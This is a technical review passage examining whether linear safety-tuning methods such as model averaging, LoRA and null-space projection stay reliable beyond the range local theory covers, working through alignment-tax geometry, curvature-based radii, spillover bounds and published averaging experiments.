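# Do linear safety-tuning methods work beyond the range that local theory can vouch for?

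## The question and the ideas it rests on

Safety tuning is further training or editing of a language model's weights to make the model refuse harmful requests or behave more safely in other ways. It tends to make the model worse at other tasks, such as mathematics, coding or translation, and researchers call this loss the alignment tax. Some of the methods that limit the loss use simple arithmetic. They average the weights of two models, add a correction of restricted form, or remove from each training step the part that would disturb other abilities.

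The mathematics that explains why such arithmetic should work applies to small changes of the weights, and nobody has settled how small they must be. In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) derives a theory of the trade-off between safety and other abilities near the starting model, and acknowledges in the limitations section that the result is local. For large changes, the approximations may fail, and the directions that represent safety and capability inside the model may rotate. Young still thinks the success of model averaging, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO) suggests that "the linear regime extends further than worst-case analysis would predict", although the theory "does not cover the global landscape".

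This is a remark in passing. The paper contains no experiment and gives no figure for the range, that is, the largest weight change for which the approximations hold. Young also says that the paper's links to earlier experiments, including those on these three methods, illustrate the theory's scope and are not evidence for it, since other geometric models of the same general kind would fit them equally well. It is therefore still open whether the methods work at distances where local theory gives no assurance and, if they do, whether that is because the model still responds linearly there or for some other reason.

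### Moving a model through weight space

A language model uses a long list of numbers, its weights, to turn text into predictions. The weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight, or 175 billion dimensions for OpenAI's GPT-3. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, moves the point. If θ₀ denotes the weights before tuning and θ₁ the weights after, the displacement is Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls this displacement a task vector and treats it as something to add, scale or reverse. Subtracting a task vector from the original model makes the model worse at that task but has little effect on its performance on control tasks.

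The update size is the length of Δθ, which depends on the norm used to measure it. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, while the spectral norm of a matrix is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. One update can be larger than another under the first norm but smaller under the second. The update size also means little unless it is compared with the length of θ₀.

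A model's loss is a score for how badly it does on a set of examples. The loss landscape is the surface formed by treating the loss at each point of weight space as a height. A basin is a region of weight space within which a measured behaviour stays nearly constant, and outside which it fails. Curvature is how fast the loss bends away from its straight-line prediction along a given direction. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes curvature in all directions, and the Fisher matrix similarly describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to weight changes in each direction. The local regime is the range of weight changes within which a first- or second-order expansion around θ₀ (a straight-line or parabolic approximation) stays accurate.

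A worst-case guarantee must hold for every weight change of a given length, so the most damaging direction sets the limit. Because curvature can differ enormously between directions, such guarantees tend to cover only short distances. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes using optimisation to find the most damaging direction. The loss along it resembles a cliff, and a short move quickly degrades every capability, even though most directions are safe. A safety update need not follow the worst direction. A long update may therefore do no harm because of the direction it took, in which case it is little evidence of how far the linear approximation holds.

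KL divergence also measures the size of a change, but at the model's output. It compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible outputs, and is zero when the models agree and grows as their probabilities diverge. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, often includes a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model to keep the tuned model close to it. Young replaces this penalty with a budget B on the length of the shift δ in the model's internal representations, ‖δ‖ ≤ B. This is a fair substitute for small shifts, but when shifts are large, the KL divergence is no longer quadratic in the shift and the budget stops tracking it.

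Two scores recur in the experiments. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. It depends heavily on the prompts. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured 1.36% on AdvBench and 34.15% on SORRY-Bench for the same model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, before their own tuning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the second score, the alignment tax, as the score on a suite of general tests before safety tuning minus the score after it.

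### The three methods

LoRA restricts the form of the update. As Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, set it up, training leaves each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes with

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Hu and colleagues found that for GPT-3 a rank of one or two could suffice in matrices whose full rank was 12,288. A low rank limits how many independent directions the update can use within a matrix, but not how far it goes along them, so even a rank-one update can be very large.

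Model averaging takes two finished models and mixes them:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α between 0 and 1.

The same formula can be written as θ₀ + αΔθ, which moves a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the starting model to the tuned one. Extrapolation sets α above 1, going past the tuned model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) averaged models from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers as the training signal. Its training data covered helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the alignment it measured is broader than refusal. *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025), which merges a model for animal sounds, notes that mixing a LoRA-tuned model with its base amounts to multiplying BA by α.

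Null-space projection removes from an update every component that would change the model on a chosen set of reference tasks. In the version by Niu and colleagues, the reference tasks are general reasoning problems. The model works through them, and the vectors that enter a given layer become the columns of a matrix K. An update Δ to that layer's weights W is harmless to the reference tasks if ΔK = 0, because then

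(W + Δ)K = WK.

To enforce this, Niu and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of KKᵀ and collect in a matrix Û those along which the reference inputs vary little or not at all. Multiplying each safety gradient by ÛÛᵀ then keeps only the part that lies along these directions. Eigenvalues are hardly ever exactly zero in practice, so the method keeps every direction whose eigenvalue is below 0.0005. Niu and colleagues also drop the KL penalty because, they argue, it pulls the model back towards an unsafe reference. NSPO's training objective therefore has no term that corresponds to Young's budget.

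### What "linear" can mean

All three methods are linear in the sense that they build the weight change by adding, scaling, averaging or projecting, or by restricting its rank. LoRA fits this description only loosely. Adding the finished product BA to W₀ is linear, but training adjusts B and A separately, and doubling both quadruples their product. This makes the training problem non-convex, so gradient descent could in principle settle in a local minimum that is not the lowest. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), theory rules this out where the network follows its first-order expansion, but little is known outside that regime.

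Linear response is a property of the model. It means that the outputs change in proportion to the weight change, as the first-order expansion has it:

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δθᵀ∇f(x; θ₀),

where f(x; θ) is the output on input x and the gradient ∇f gives its sensitivity to each weight at the starting point. Halve the weight change and the change in output halves too.

"Linear" can also describe how a model represents concepts. As a model processes text, it produces intermediate vectors called activations. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "this request is harmful" corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activations. Young's theory rests on this hypothesis, with one direction for safety and others for capabilities. It also assumes linear response, since it takes the shift in activations on input x to be J(x)Δθ, where Δθ is the change in weights and J(x)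 is the matrix of first derivatives. The hypothesis can hold even when linear response fails, because a concept may have a fixed direction in a model whose activations move along a curve as the weights change.

### Why a working method does not prove a linear response

Young takes the success of linear methods to suggest that the model responds linearly. The reverse inference would be safe enough, since a linear response would make averaging predictable. But averaging can also succeed in a model that does not respond linearly, and some of its success would be hard to explain in one that did. If outputs moved in proportion to α, and test scores in proportion to outputs, the halfway model would have half the safety gain and half the alignment tax. Young's own account treats averaging as linear in this way, because it takes the shift at α to be α times the full shift. It therefore assumes the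 linear response that the success of averaging is supposed to suggest. If an averaged model keeps most of the gain and loses most of the tax, some step between weights and scores must be nonlinear.

*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports a clear case of accuracy changing nonlinearly between two sets of weights, though it studied merging in a one-pass decision encoder, not a safety-tuned chat model. Accuracy was 72.9% with the released weights and 92.6% after fine-tuning, and an equal average of the two sets of weights scored 6.9 points above the midpoint of those accuracies. This result doesn't establish that the model's underlying scores also changed nonlinearly. Accuracy counts only which answer ranks first, so it can level off while the scores are still changing linearly. Attack success rate has the same limitation because it reduces each reply to a refusal or an answer.

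A better test replaces the network with its own first-order expansion. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) did this in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* with CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. They fine-tuned each model on eight image-classification tasks, added the eight task vectors together, and applied the sum to both the real network and the expansion. For ViT-B/32, average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4% in the real network but reached only 57.1% in the expansion. Most of the gain from this linear operation therefore depended on the nonlinear part of the network. Subtracting a task vector, however, removed the target task more thoroughly from the expansion than from the real network, with a similar loss of accuracy on a control task. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic requires weight disentanglement, the property that adding one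 task's weight change alters the model only on that task's inputs. The model's response on those inputs can still be nonlinear.

Other explanations also do not require linear response. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the success of averaging to a shared basin: models tuned from the same start tend to end up in one low-loss region, and the line between them stays inside it. Null-space projection may need even fewer assumptions. The identity (W + Δ)K = WK holds however large Δ is, and if every altered matrix satisfies it, the network's outputs on the reference inputs do not change. The preservation of abilities on those inputs would then follow from algebra alone and would give no evidence about how the network responds to other inputs.

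None of this shows that language models respond nonlinearly to safety tuning. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order approximation errors between about 0.0007 and 0.02 for four language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, on a sentiment task and a coin-flip task. These errors are small, but neither task involves refusal. Whether a model responds linearly has to be measured case by case, yet *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that several earlier studies simply assumed that fine-tuning stays close to the linear approximation.

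How strongly a given success supports Young's suggestion therefore depends on a few questions. How large was the weight change, in a stated norm and relative to the original weights? A mixing ratio, rank or learning rate is not enough to answer this, because none of them determines the length of Δθ. What, if anything, did local theory predict for a change of that size? What did the experimenters measure, and could their choice of score have hidden a nonlinearity or created one? Does the result show that the model responded linearly, or would a wide basin, a harmless direction or plain algebra have given the same result?

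## What local theory predicts and how far it reaches

### Young's model of the trade-off

Young describes safety tuning by its effect on the activations at one layer of a model, a vector h with d entries. A fixed unit vector v* is the safety direction, and the inner product ⟨v*, h⟩ measures how much safety-relevant content h carries. Each capability, such as mathematics or translation, has its own unit vector cᵢ. This is the direction in which a score for that capability rises fastest as h moves away from its value in the starting model. If tuning shifts h by δ, the safety gain and the capability changes are, to first order,

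ΔS = ⟨v*, δ⟩ and ΔCᵢ = ⟨cᵢ, δ⟩.

Both would grow without limit if δ could. The KL penalty supplies the limit, because for a small shift

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where π_θ and π_ref are the output probabilities of the tuned model and the reference model. F is the Fisher matrix, taken here with respect to activations instead of weights. A cap on the KL divergence therefore confines δ to an ellipsoid, which is narrow in the directions to which the outputs are most sensitive. Young replaces F with its average eigenvalue, which turns the ellipsoid into a ball, ‖δ‖ ≤ B.

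The average sensitivity can be very different from the sensitivity in a particular direction. Suppose a layer has 1,000 directions, one with sensitivity 1,000 and the rest with none, so the average is 1. For a shift of 0.1 along the sensitive direction, the ellipsoid version gives a KL divergence of 5, while the ball version, which uses the average, gives 0.005. Young also treats the ellipsoid, by stretching the coordinates until it becomes a ball, but this changes the angles between the safety and capability directions, and the rest of the theory depends on those angles.

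With a single capability c, only the plane that contains v* and c matters, because the part of δ perpendicular to both changes neither score. Let α now stand for the angle between v* and c, not for a mixing ratio. With v* along the first axis, c = (cos α, sin α), so ΔS = δ₁ and ΔC = δ₁ cos α + δ₂ sin α. Once ΔC is fixed, δ₁ determines δ₂, and the largest δ₁ that still fits inside the ball gives the frontier:

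ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

This is the most safety that any shift within the budget can buy at a given change in capability.

With several capabilities, the angle gives way to the tax rate τ = ‖P_C v*‖². Here P_C v* is the part of the safety direction that lies in the space spanned by all the capability directions. For one capability, τ = cos²α. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is

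B√(1 − τ).

If α = 120° and B = 1, then τ = 0.25. A shift along v* uses the whole budget on safety and gives ΔS = 1 and ΔC = −0.5. A shift perpendicular to c has no effect on capability and gives ΔS = √0.75, or about 0.87. In this example, giving up 13% of the safety gain removes the alignment tax.

Because τ is a square, it does not show whether a shift along v* helps or harms capability. At 60° it is also 0.25, but there the shift raises capability by 0.5. Young describes τ = 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability, and treats an angle near zero as the hard problem. Under the paper's own definitions, though, an angle of zero gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, and they conflict only when the angle is obtuse. Young separately discusses the case where both rise, calling it a "negative tax". It is safer to read τ as the strength of the coupling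 between safety and capability, which may be helpful or harmful.

The frontier also has no length scale: doubling B and ΔC doubles ΔS, whatever the size of the shift. The equation therefore can't show how far it holds, and any limit has to come from the terms that the first-order expansion dropped.

### What has to stay fixed

The frontier is valid only while the KL divergence stays quadratic in the shift, the safety and capability directions do not change, and the average shift can represent the shift on every input.

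Each direction cᵢ is a gradient at the starting model, and if the capability score is a curved function of h, its gradient turns as h moves. Suppose an update starts perpendicular to c, but c has turned by 10° by the end. Each further unit of shift can then change capability by up to 0.17 units, although the theory predicts no change. Young suggests that such departures from linearity appear as slack, which would make the predicted trade-off a lower bound on the difficulty. The paper doesn't prove this, and it need not hold, because a curved score can fall by either more or less than its gradient predicts.

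Young also simplifies by analysing the mean of the shift J(x)Δθ, which differs from one input to the next. Suppose an update moves 99% of prompts by +1 along the safety direction and the remaining 1% by −5. The mean shift is +0.94, but the 1% have become much less safe, and an attacker will look for those prompts. Young therefore limits the theory to average-case results such as benchmark scores. Even for these, the mean shift is enough only if the capability gradient is the same on every input, or at least uncorrelated with the shift.

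The quadratic estimate of the KL divergence can be checked by hand for a model that either refuses or answers. If the model refuses with probability p before tuning, its logit is ln(p/(1 − p)). When tuning shifts that logit by s, the quadratic estimate is ½p(1 − p)s². The true KL divergence depends on which model comes first in the formula, and Young's penalty puts the tuned model first.

| Change | Quadratic estimate | KL, tuned model first | KL, reference model first |
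|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice shifted by 0.5 logits | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| Even choice shifted by 4 logits | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 99% refusal lowered to 50% | 0.10 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1% refusal raised to 99% | 0.42 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The estimate is good for the small shift but too high for some large shifts and too low for others. The factor p(1 − p) measures how sensitive the choice is to its logit. It is 0.25 for an even choice and shrinks as the model becomes more certain, so an estimate made at the even choice is too high. At 99% the factor is only 0.0099, and it grows 25-fold as the probability falls to 50%, so an estimate made at 99% is too low. Reversing the order of the models changes the size of the error but not its direction.

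A cap on the KL divergence therefore allows a longer shift than B suggests when the model was undecided about a choice, and a shorter one when it was confident. The last row, in which a model that almost always complies becomes one that almost always refuses, is closest to the purpose of safety tuning. The quadratic estimate in that row is too low by a factor of more than ten.

In all four rows, the error arises entirely in the step from logits to probabilities, so the logit could have moved in exact proportion to the weight change. A large KL divergence is therefore enough to invalidate Young's budget, but it is not evidence that the network responds nonlinearly.

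### Where a worst-case radius comes from

Taylor's theorem puts a limit on the error of a linear approximation. For a loss L,

L(θ₀ + Δθ) = L(θ₀) + ∇L(θ₀)ᵀΔθ + R, with |R| ≤ ½M‖Δθ‖².

M is the largest absolute curvature in any direction at any point within a distance ‖Δθ‖ of the start, θ₀. The approximation is guaranteed to be wrong by at most ε out to a distance of √(2ε/M). Measuring the curvature only at θ₀ can underestimate M, even if every direction is checked, because the curvature may be greater further out.

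Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, derive a radius of this kind for safety. Their method, ShaPO, trains a model so that its safety loss stays low both at the current weights and at nearby weights chosen to raise it. They count the model as safe while this loss is below a threshold T, and they assume that the gradient at the current weights is about zero. The loss after a move of length δ is then at most L + ½λmax δ², where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the model stays safe if

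δ ≤ √(2(T − L)/λmax).

This derivation drops the terms beyond second order, so it gives a guarantee only if the loss is exactly quadratic. It also assumes that the model's safety loss has zero gradient, which means gradient training on that loss would no longer change the model. The formula therefore suits a finished model that faces later changes better than a model about to undergo safety tuning.

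Yang and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue on LLaMA-3-8B, in the part of weight space that they link to safety. It was 25.2 for the base model and 15.0 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It was 6.2 after the version of ShaPO that uses the same kind of preference data. If the loss is allowed to rise by 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 0.089 for the base model and 0.18 after ShaPO. The fourfold reduction in curvature only doubles the radius, because the radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature.

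### Between the worst direction and a random one

An invented example shows how little we can learn from such a radius about most directions. Suppose a model has a billion weights and an exactly quadratic loss, with zero gradient at the start. The curvature is 1,000 in each of 100 perpendicular directions and zero in all the others, and the loss is allowed to rise by at most 0.1.

The worst direction is any of the 100 sharp ones, and the worst-case radius is √(0.2/1,000), or about 0.014. If the gradient had length 10 along a sharp direction instead of zero, the radius would shrink to about 0.007.

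On average, a random direction spreads its squared length evenly over all billion dimensions, so only one part in ten million falls in the sharp ones. The average curvature along it is 100 × 1,000/10⁹ = 0.0001, so the loss rises by 0.1 only at a distance of √(0.2/0.0001), or about 45, which is more than 3,000 times the worst-case radius. If a typical weight had size 0.02, the full weight vector would have a length of about 630. The random move could cover 7% of that length, and the worst-case move 0.002%.

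Updates from real training fall somewhere between the two. A training gradient is built from the model's sensitivities on the training examples, so it points in directions to which the outputs respond. A random direction in a space this large hardly touches them, and an update that changes refusals cannot be as harmless as random noise. But training does not look for the direction that most damages mathematics or coding either. The quantity that matters is the share q of the update's squared length that lies in the sharp directions. In the example, the safe distance is √(0.2/(1,000q)):

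- q = 1 gives 0.014, the worst case.
- q = 1% gives 0.14.
- q = 0.01% gives 1.4.
- q = 0.00001% gives 45, the random case.

Neither the length of an update nor its rank determines q. The value of q can also change during training, because the gradient changes direction as the weights move. The Alignment Instability Condition, a set of geometric conditions under which fine-tuning erodes safety, concerns updates that begin in harmless directions and bend towards harmful ones.

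Some evidence suggests that sensitivity in real models is just as lopsided. Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, and ranked neurons by how closely they matched its direction. Fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the rise in safety loss under worst-case perturbations, while random sets of the same size contributed far less. However, protecting the selected neurons during training had a modest effect. On four benchmarks unlike the training data, average attack success under one automated judge was 28.8% with plain DPO, 28.6% with random neurons protected, 26.8% with all neurons protected, and 26.3% with the selected neurons protected.

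This weakens Young's remark that linear methods succeed further out than worst-case analysis would predict. In the example, the second-order theory is exactly right at every distance, yet an update with q = 0.01% can be a hundred times as long as the worst-case radius without causing harm. The local approximation predicts this success once the direction is known. A real test of local theory has to use the slope and curvature along the update that training produced, and compare the predicted change with the measured one.

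### Side effects inside the local regime

A small update can keep a model well within the range of local theory and still change its behaviour on unrelated inputs. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a lower bound on such changes, which they call fine-tuning spillover. Spillover is half the mean squared difference between the outputs of the tuned and original models on some evaluation population, such as the tasks the tuning was meant to leave unchanged.

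Their argument is simplest for a linear model. Let the fine-tuning set have m examples with k outputs each, and let r₀ be the vector of errors that tuning must correct. Gradient descent moves the weights only within the fine-tuning tangent space, the span of the model's gradients on those examples. If σmax is the largest factor by which a weight change can alter the outputs on the examples, removing the errors requires a move of at least ‖r₀‖/σmax. The tangent-space overlap γ is a floor on how strongly the evaluation outputs respond to a move of unit length in any direction within the tangent space. The spillover is then at least

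½(γ‖r₀‖/σmax)².

The theorem extends this to nonlinear models, with an unspecified constant in place of ½, provided that tuning stays in the lazy regime. In this regime the weights move so little that the gradients barely change along the way. Awasthi and colleagues must therefore bound two errors. One is the part of the update that leaves the original tangent space as the gradients turn, which they show to be at most quadratic in the size of the correction. The other is the gap between the network and its linear expansion. If β measures how fast the gradients on the evaluation inputs change with the weights, the mean squared gap is at most

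β²‖Δθ‖⁴/3.

This gives the length scale that Young's frontier lacks. For a move within the tangent space, the root-mean-square first-order change in the evaluation outputs is at least γ‖Δθ‖, and the gap is at most β‖Δθ‖²/√3. The gap is therefore guaranteed to stay below a tenth of the first-order change as long as ‖Δθ‖ is under about 0.17γ/β. Awasthi and colleagues work out the constants for linear regression, polynomial regression and a two-layer network, but not for a language model, so there is no figure to compare with the size of an actual safety update.

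They tested the theorem on small synthetic models, the most complex being a single attention layer followed by a small network. Spillover rose with the overlap. Penalising movement away from the original weights shortened the updates substantially, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large. Distance between inputs predicted spillover poorly. Widening the spread of the evaluation inputs moved them further from the tuning examples on average, yet spillover increased.

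Under the theorem, a weight change may be small enough for the linear expansion to predict its effects accurately, yet those effects may still be harmful. Near the starting model, the alignment tax is a first-order effect, so shrinking the update reduces the tax and the safety gain together. Only changing the update's direction alters the ratio between them, as Young's angle also implies.

The theorem's relevance to safety tuning is less certain. The proof covers squared loss and plain gradient descent, whereas safety tuning normally uses other losses and optimisers. The overlap is also a minimum over the whole tangent space, so the bound weakens as examples are added. If every score over a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word pieces counts as an output, 10,000 target positions give mk = 10⁹. That equals the number of weights in a billion-weight model, but the theorem is meant for mk far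 below the number of weights. Even in the simplest setting, linear regression, the guaranteed spillover can be slight, because it falls in proportion to 1/d when inputs are spread evenly in d dimensions.

### A certified ball for GPT-2

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) gives a number for a safe distance in a language model. The method needs a safety margin m, the amount by which the starting model passes a test, and a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the test score can change per unit of movement in the weights. No move shorter than r = m/L can use up the margin. L has to hold in every direction and throughout the ball of radius r around the starting weights, but the loss need not be quadratic, nor the response linear.

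Scrivens fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, for 30 steps on Wikipedia text, using rank-4 LoRA matrices with 147,456 trainable parameters in total. "Safe" here means that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stays below twice its value after fine-tuning; it has nothing to do with refusal. That value was 16.3, so the threshold was 32.6 and the margin 16.31. Scrivens estimated L by perturbing the parameters in 100 random directions, multiplied the result by five to be conservative, and obtained 0.168.

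The paper reports "r = m/L = 2.53", but dividing the margin m (16.31) by the Lipschitz constant L (0.168) gives about 97. Scrivens capped the radius at half the length of the parameter vector θ₀, and this cap, not the margin or the Lipschitz constant, determined the published figure. The length of θ₀ is about 5.1, apparently for the LoRA parameters and not for GPT-2's own weights.

All 50 random perturbations inside the ball passed the test, and the smallest remaining margin was 16.26. The bound is loose. Over a distance of 2.53, a constant of 0.168 allows the margin to fall by 0.43, but it fell by only 0.05, so the bound overstates the fall more than eightfold. The safety factor of five explains most of the gap. Scrivens calls the bound tight because 16.26 is within 0.3% of the full margin, but a bound is tight only if the observed fall nearly reaches the allowed fall. The experiment did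 find that perplexity is almost flat in random directions out to half the length of θ₀.

The bound is loose for random directions, but it may still be too optimistic for the worst one. If perplexity were a linear function of the 147,456 parameters, its slope in a typical random direction would be about 1/384 of its steepest slope, since 384 is the square root of 147,456. Taking the largest of 100 random slopes would raise the estimate about threefold, and the safety factor would raise it another fivefold, but it would still be about 26 times too small. Correcting for this would shrink the uncapped radius from 97 to about 4. If the estimate was a typical slope instead of the largest of 100, the radius would be about 1.3, which is less than 2.53. Scrivens acknowledges that the certificate is conditional on the estimated constant, and 50 random tests can't show whether the bound holds in every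 direction, because they would almost certainly miss a few sharp ones.

Scrivens also derives a constant from the network's architecture without any sampling. For GPT-2 this gives a radius of 0.00018 per layer, enough for about 3.5 training steps. This radius is about 14,000 times smaller than 2.53, although the two are not strictly comparable because the analytic margin limits the change in the network's output, not in perplexity. Even this radius may be too large, because the published values match a margin of about 0.3 divided by the number of layers and by each layer's constant. They leave out the factors by which later layers can amplify a change, which Scrivens includes in the derivation.

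Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), applies the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, again with rank-4 LoRA. The radius was 0.0110, but the total displacement was 2.583, or 234 radii, because the method re-centred the ball during the run. Whenever a step would have left the current ball, the method tested the new weights on ten prompts and, if they passed, centred a new ball on them. Of 200 steps, 158 stayed inside a ball and the other 42 all passed the test. The total displacement therefore depends on 42 separate checks, and no single certificate extended beyond 0.0110. In a second run with 50 test prompts instead of ten, 20 of the 49 checks failed.

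## Averaging two models and going beyond the tuned one

Averaging and extrapolation both place a model on one straight line,

θ(a) = θ₀ + aΔθ,

with a = 1 for the tuned model, a smaller a for averaging and a larger one for extrapolation. Varying a changes the length of the update but not its direction, so departures from linear response should be easy to see along this line.

### What a bend in the curves adds

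Let S(a) be the safety gained by moving to a, and T(a) the alignment tax. If both are linear in a, then S(a) = aS(1) and T(a) = aT(1). On a plot of gain against tax, every averaged model then lies on the straight segment between the two originals, so averaging changes the amounts of gain and tax but not the ratio between them.

To beat that segment, at least one of the curves has to bend. Any parabola that is zero at a = 0 can be written in the form used here:

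S(a) = S(1)·[a + p·a(1 − a)]

T(a) = T(1)·[a − q·a(1 − a)]

A positive p means that the safety gain arrives early along the line, and a positive q means that the tax arrives late. The share of the gain that an averaged model keeps, minus the share of the tax that it pays, is

(p + q)·a(1 − a).

This bonus is zero when both responses are linear; otherwise it is largest at the halfway point. If safety is linear (p = 0) and the tax grows with the square of a (q = 1), the halfway model has half the safety gain and a quarter of the tax. If safety levels off (p = 1) and the tax is linear (q = 0), it has three quarters of the gain and half the tax.

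Beyond a = 1 the factor a(1 − a) is negative, so the same curvature makes the trade-off worse under extrapolation. With a linear gain and a quadratic tax, going to a = 1.5 gives 1.5 times the gain for 2.25 times the tax. With the levelling-off gain, S(1.5) falls to 0.75 of S(1). If averaging and extrapolation both improve the trade-off for the same model and scores, a single parabola for each curve cannot explain the result.

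A purely quadratic tax also requires the starting model to be at a flat maximum of ability along the line. Otherwise the tax has a first-order part and q is below 1. But if tuning improves an ability at first and harms it later, q exceeds 1, and an averaged model can do better on that task than either original model.

A second-order expansion produces a parabola, so local theory can still account for one. Successful averaging is therefore evidence against the model responding linearly over the whole update, but it doesn't show that the update has left the local regime. The curvature may also come from the score rather than from the network's outputs.

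### Averaging a model with its own starting point

Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions and took the result as θ₀. Their main tuning method was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. They measured the alignment tax on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose over ten rounds, reading and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense accuracy rose and then fell.

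Averaging gave a better trade-off between the tax and the reward than nearly every alternative across the settings tried. The alternatives included early stopping, penalties on the distance from θ₀, LoRA, a penalty on changes in the outputs, and a running average of the weights during training. All of these methods reduced both the tax and the reward. Mixing pretraining text into the tuning data beat averaging only on reading comprehension, even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data.

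One of the comparisons doubles as a test of local theory. For proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, Lin and colleagues varied the weight η of the KL penalty between 0.05 and 0.2. Suppose the reward is linear in the weight change, with gradient g, and the KL divergence is quadratic, with Fisher matrix F. Training then maximises

gᵀΔθ − ½η·ΔθᵀFΔθ,

and the solution is Δθ = F⁻¹g/η. Doubling the penalty halves the update and leaves its direction alone, which is exactly what averaging at a = 0.5 does. Local theory therefore predicts that the two methods trace the same trade-off. Lin and colleagues found averaging much more effective.

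The mismatch may be partly due to the difficulty of training with PPO. Training often collapsed, and Lin and colleagues ran their final settings with three random seeds and kept the best model, so the penalised models may not have been the true optima. But the result still goes against the linear picture for the method that Young's budget was meant to describe.

It is harder to determine how far the averaged models bend away from the straight segment. Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without hurting alignment performance. Their formula multiplies the tuned model by this ratio, so the recommended model would be at a = 0.2. It would keep the full reward with a fifth of the update, so almost all of the gain would have to arrive early. A parabola that reaches the full gain at a = 0.2 must overshoot it later, since it needs p = 5 and peaks at 1.8 times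 the tuned model's gain. If the ratio instead applied to the starting model, the recommended model would be at a = 0.8. A mild bend would explain this, since a quadratic tax at a = 0.8 is 64% of the full tax. The paper doesn't make clear which convention the recommendation follows, but under either one, a full reward with a reduced tax lies above the straight segment.

None of these scores is a refusal rate, and a mixing ratio alone does not allow a comparison with a worst-case radius.

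### Averaging some layers and not others

Lin and colleagues also divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into input, middle and output groups, and averaged one group at a time while keeping the tuned weights in the other two. Averaging the input layers improved both the reward and the ability scores, and the same happened in models tuned with DPO and PPO.

Under linear response, this could happen only if the input layers' share of the update had lowered the reward, so that removing some of it helped. Small gradient steps on the reward near θ₀ would not produce such an update, because each layer group would move along its own gradient and either raise the reward or leave it unchanged. Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains on selected answers and not directly on the reward, so the input layers' share could have lowered the reward slightly. An interaction between layers seems a more likely cause.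 A change to the input layers that helped early in training may no longer suit the middle and output layers, which have since moved.

This led to heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each layer group its own ratio. The method samples answers from the tuned model, keeps about 2,000 that score well, and chooses the ratios that make those answers most probable while holding the average ratio fixed. With three groups, it improved on plain averaging across several tuning algorithms. With six or nine, the reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

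Unequal ratios can beat a uniform ratio even if everything is linear, provided that layers differ in how much reward they contribute per unit of tax. Their success is therefore not evidence of curvature. Suppose the update to one group of layers contributes 6 units of reward and 2 of tax, and the update to another contributes 4 of reward and 8 of tax. A ratio of 0.5 for both gives 5 units of reward for 5 of tax. Keeping all of the first update and none of the second has the same average ratio but gives 6 units of reward for 2 of tax.

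The published scores for two 7-billion-parameter chat models are harder to reconcile with linear response. Heterogeneous averaging at 0.2 raised the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference from 8.10% to 9.32% for Zephyr-7B-β, and from 11.3% to 11.5% for Zephyr-7B-Gemma. For Zephyr-7B-β, reading comprehension also rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. Under linear response, a plain average could outscore the tuned model only if the starting model scored higher still, which would mean that tuning had made the answers worse. An average with separate ratios for each layer group could also outscore it if at least one group's update was harmful by itself. The gains are small, though, and the table has no error bars.

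Lin and colleagues explain averaging by the diversity of features. In their simplified model, a classifier relies on n features, each of which fails with probability p (a different p from the one above), and two such classifiers share n₀ of them. Averaging helps more when the two tasks are alike than when they are unrelated, and the difference is

F(√2(1 − p)n/√(n + n₀)) − F((1 − p)√n),

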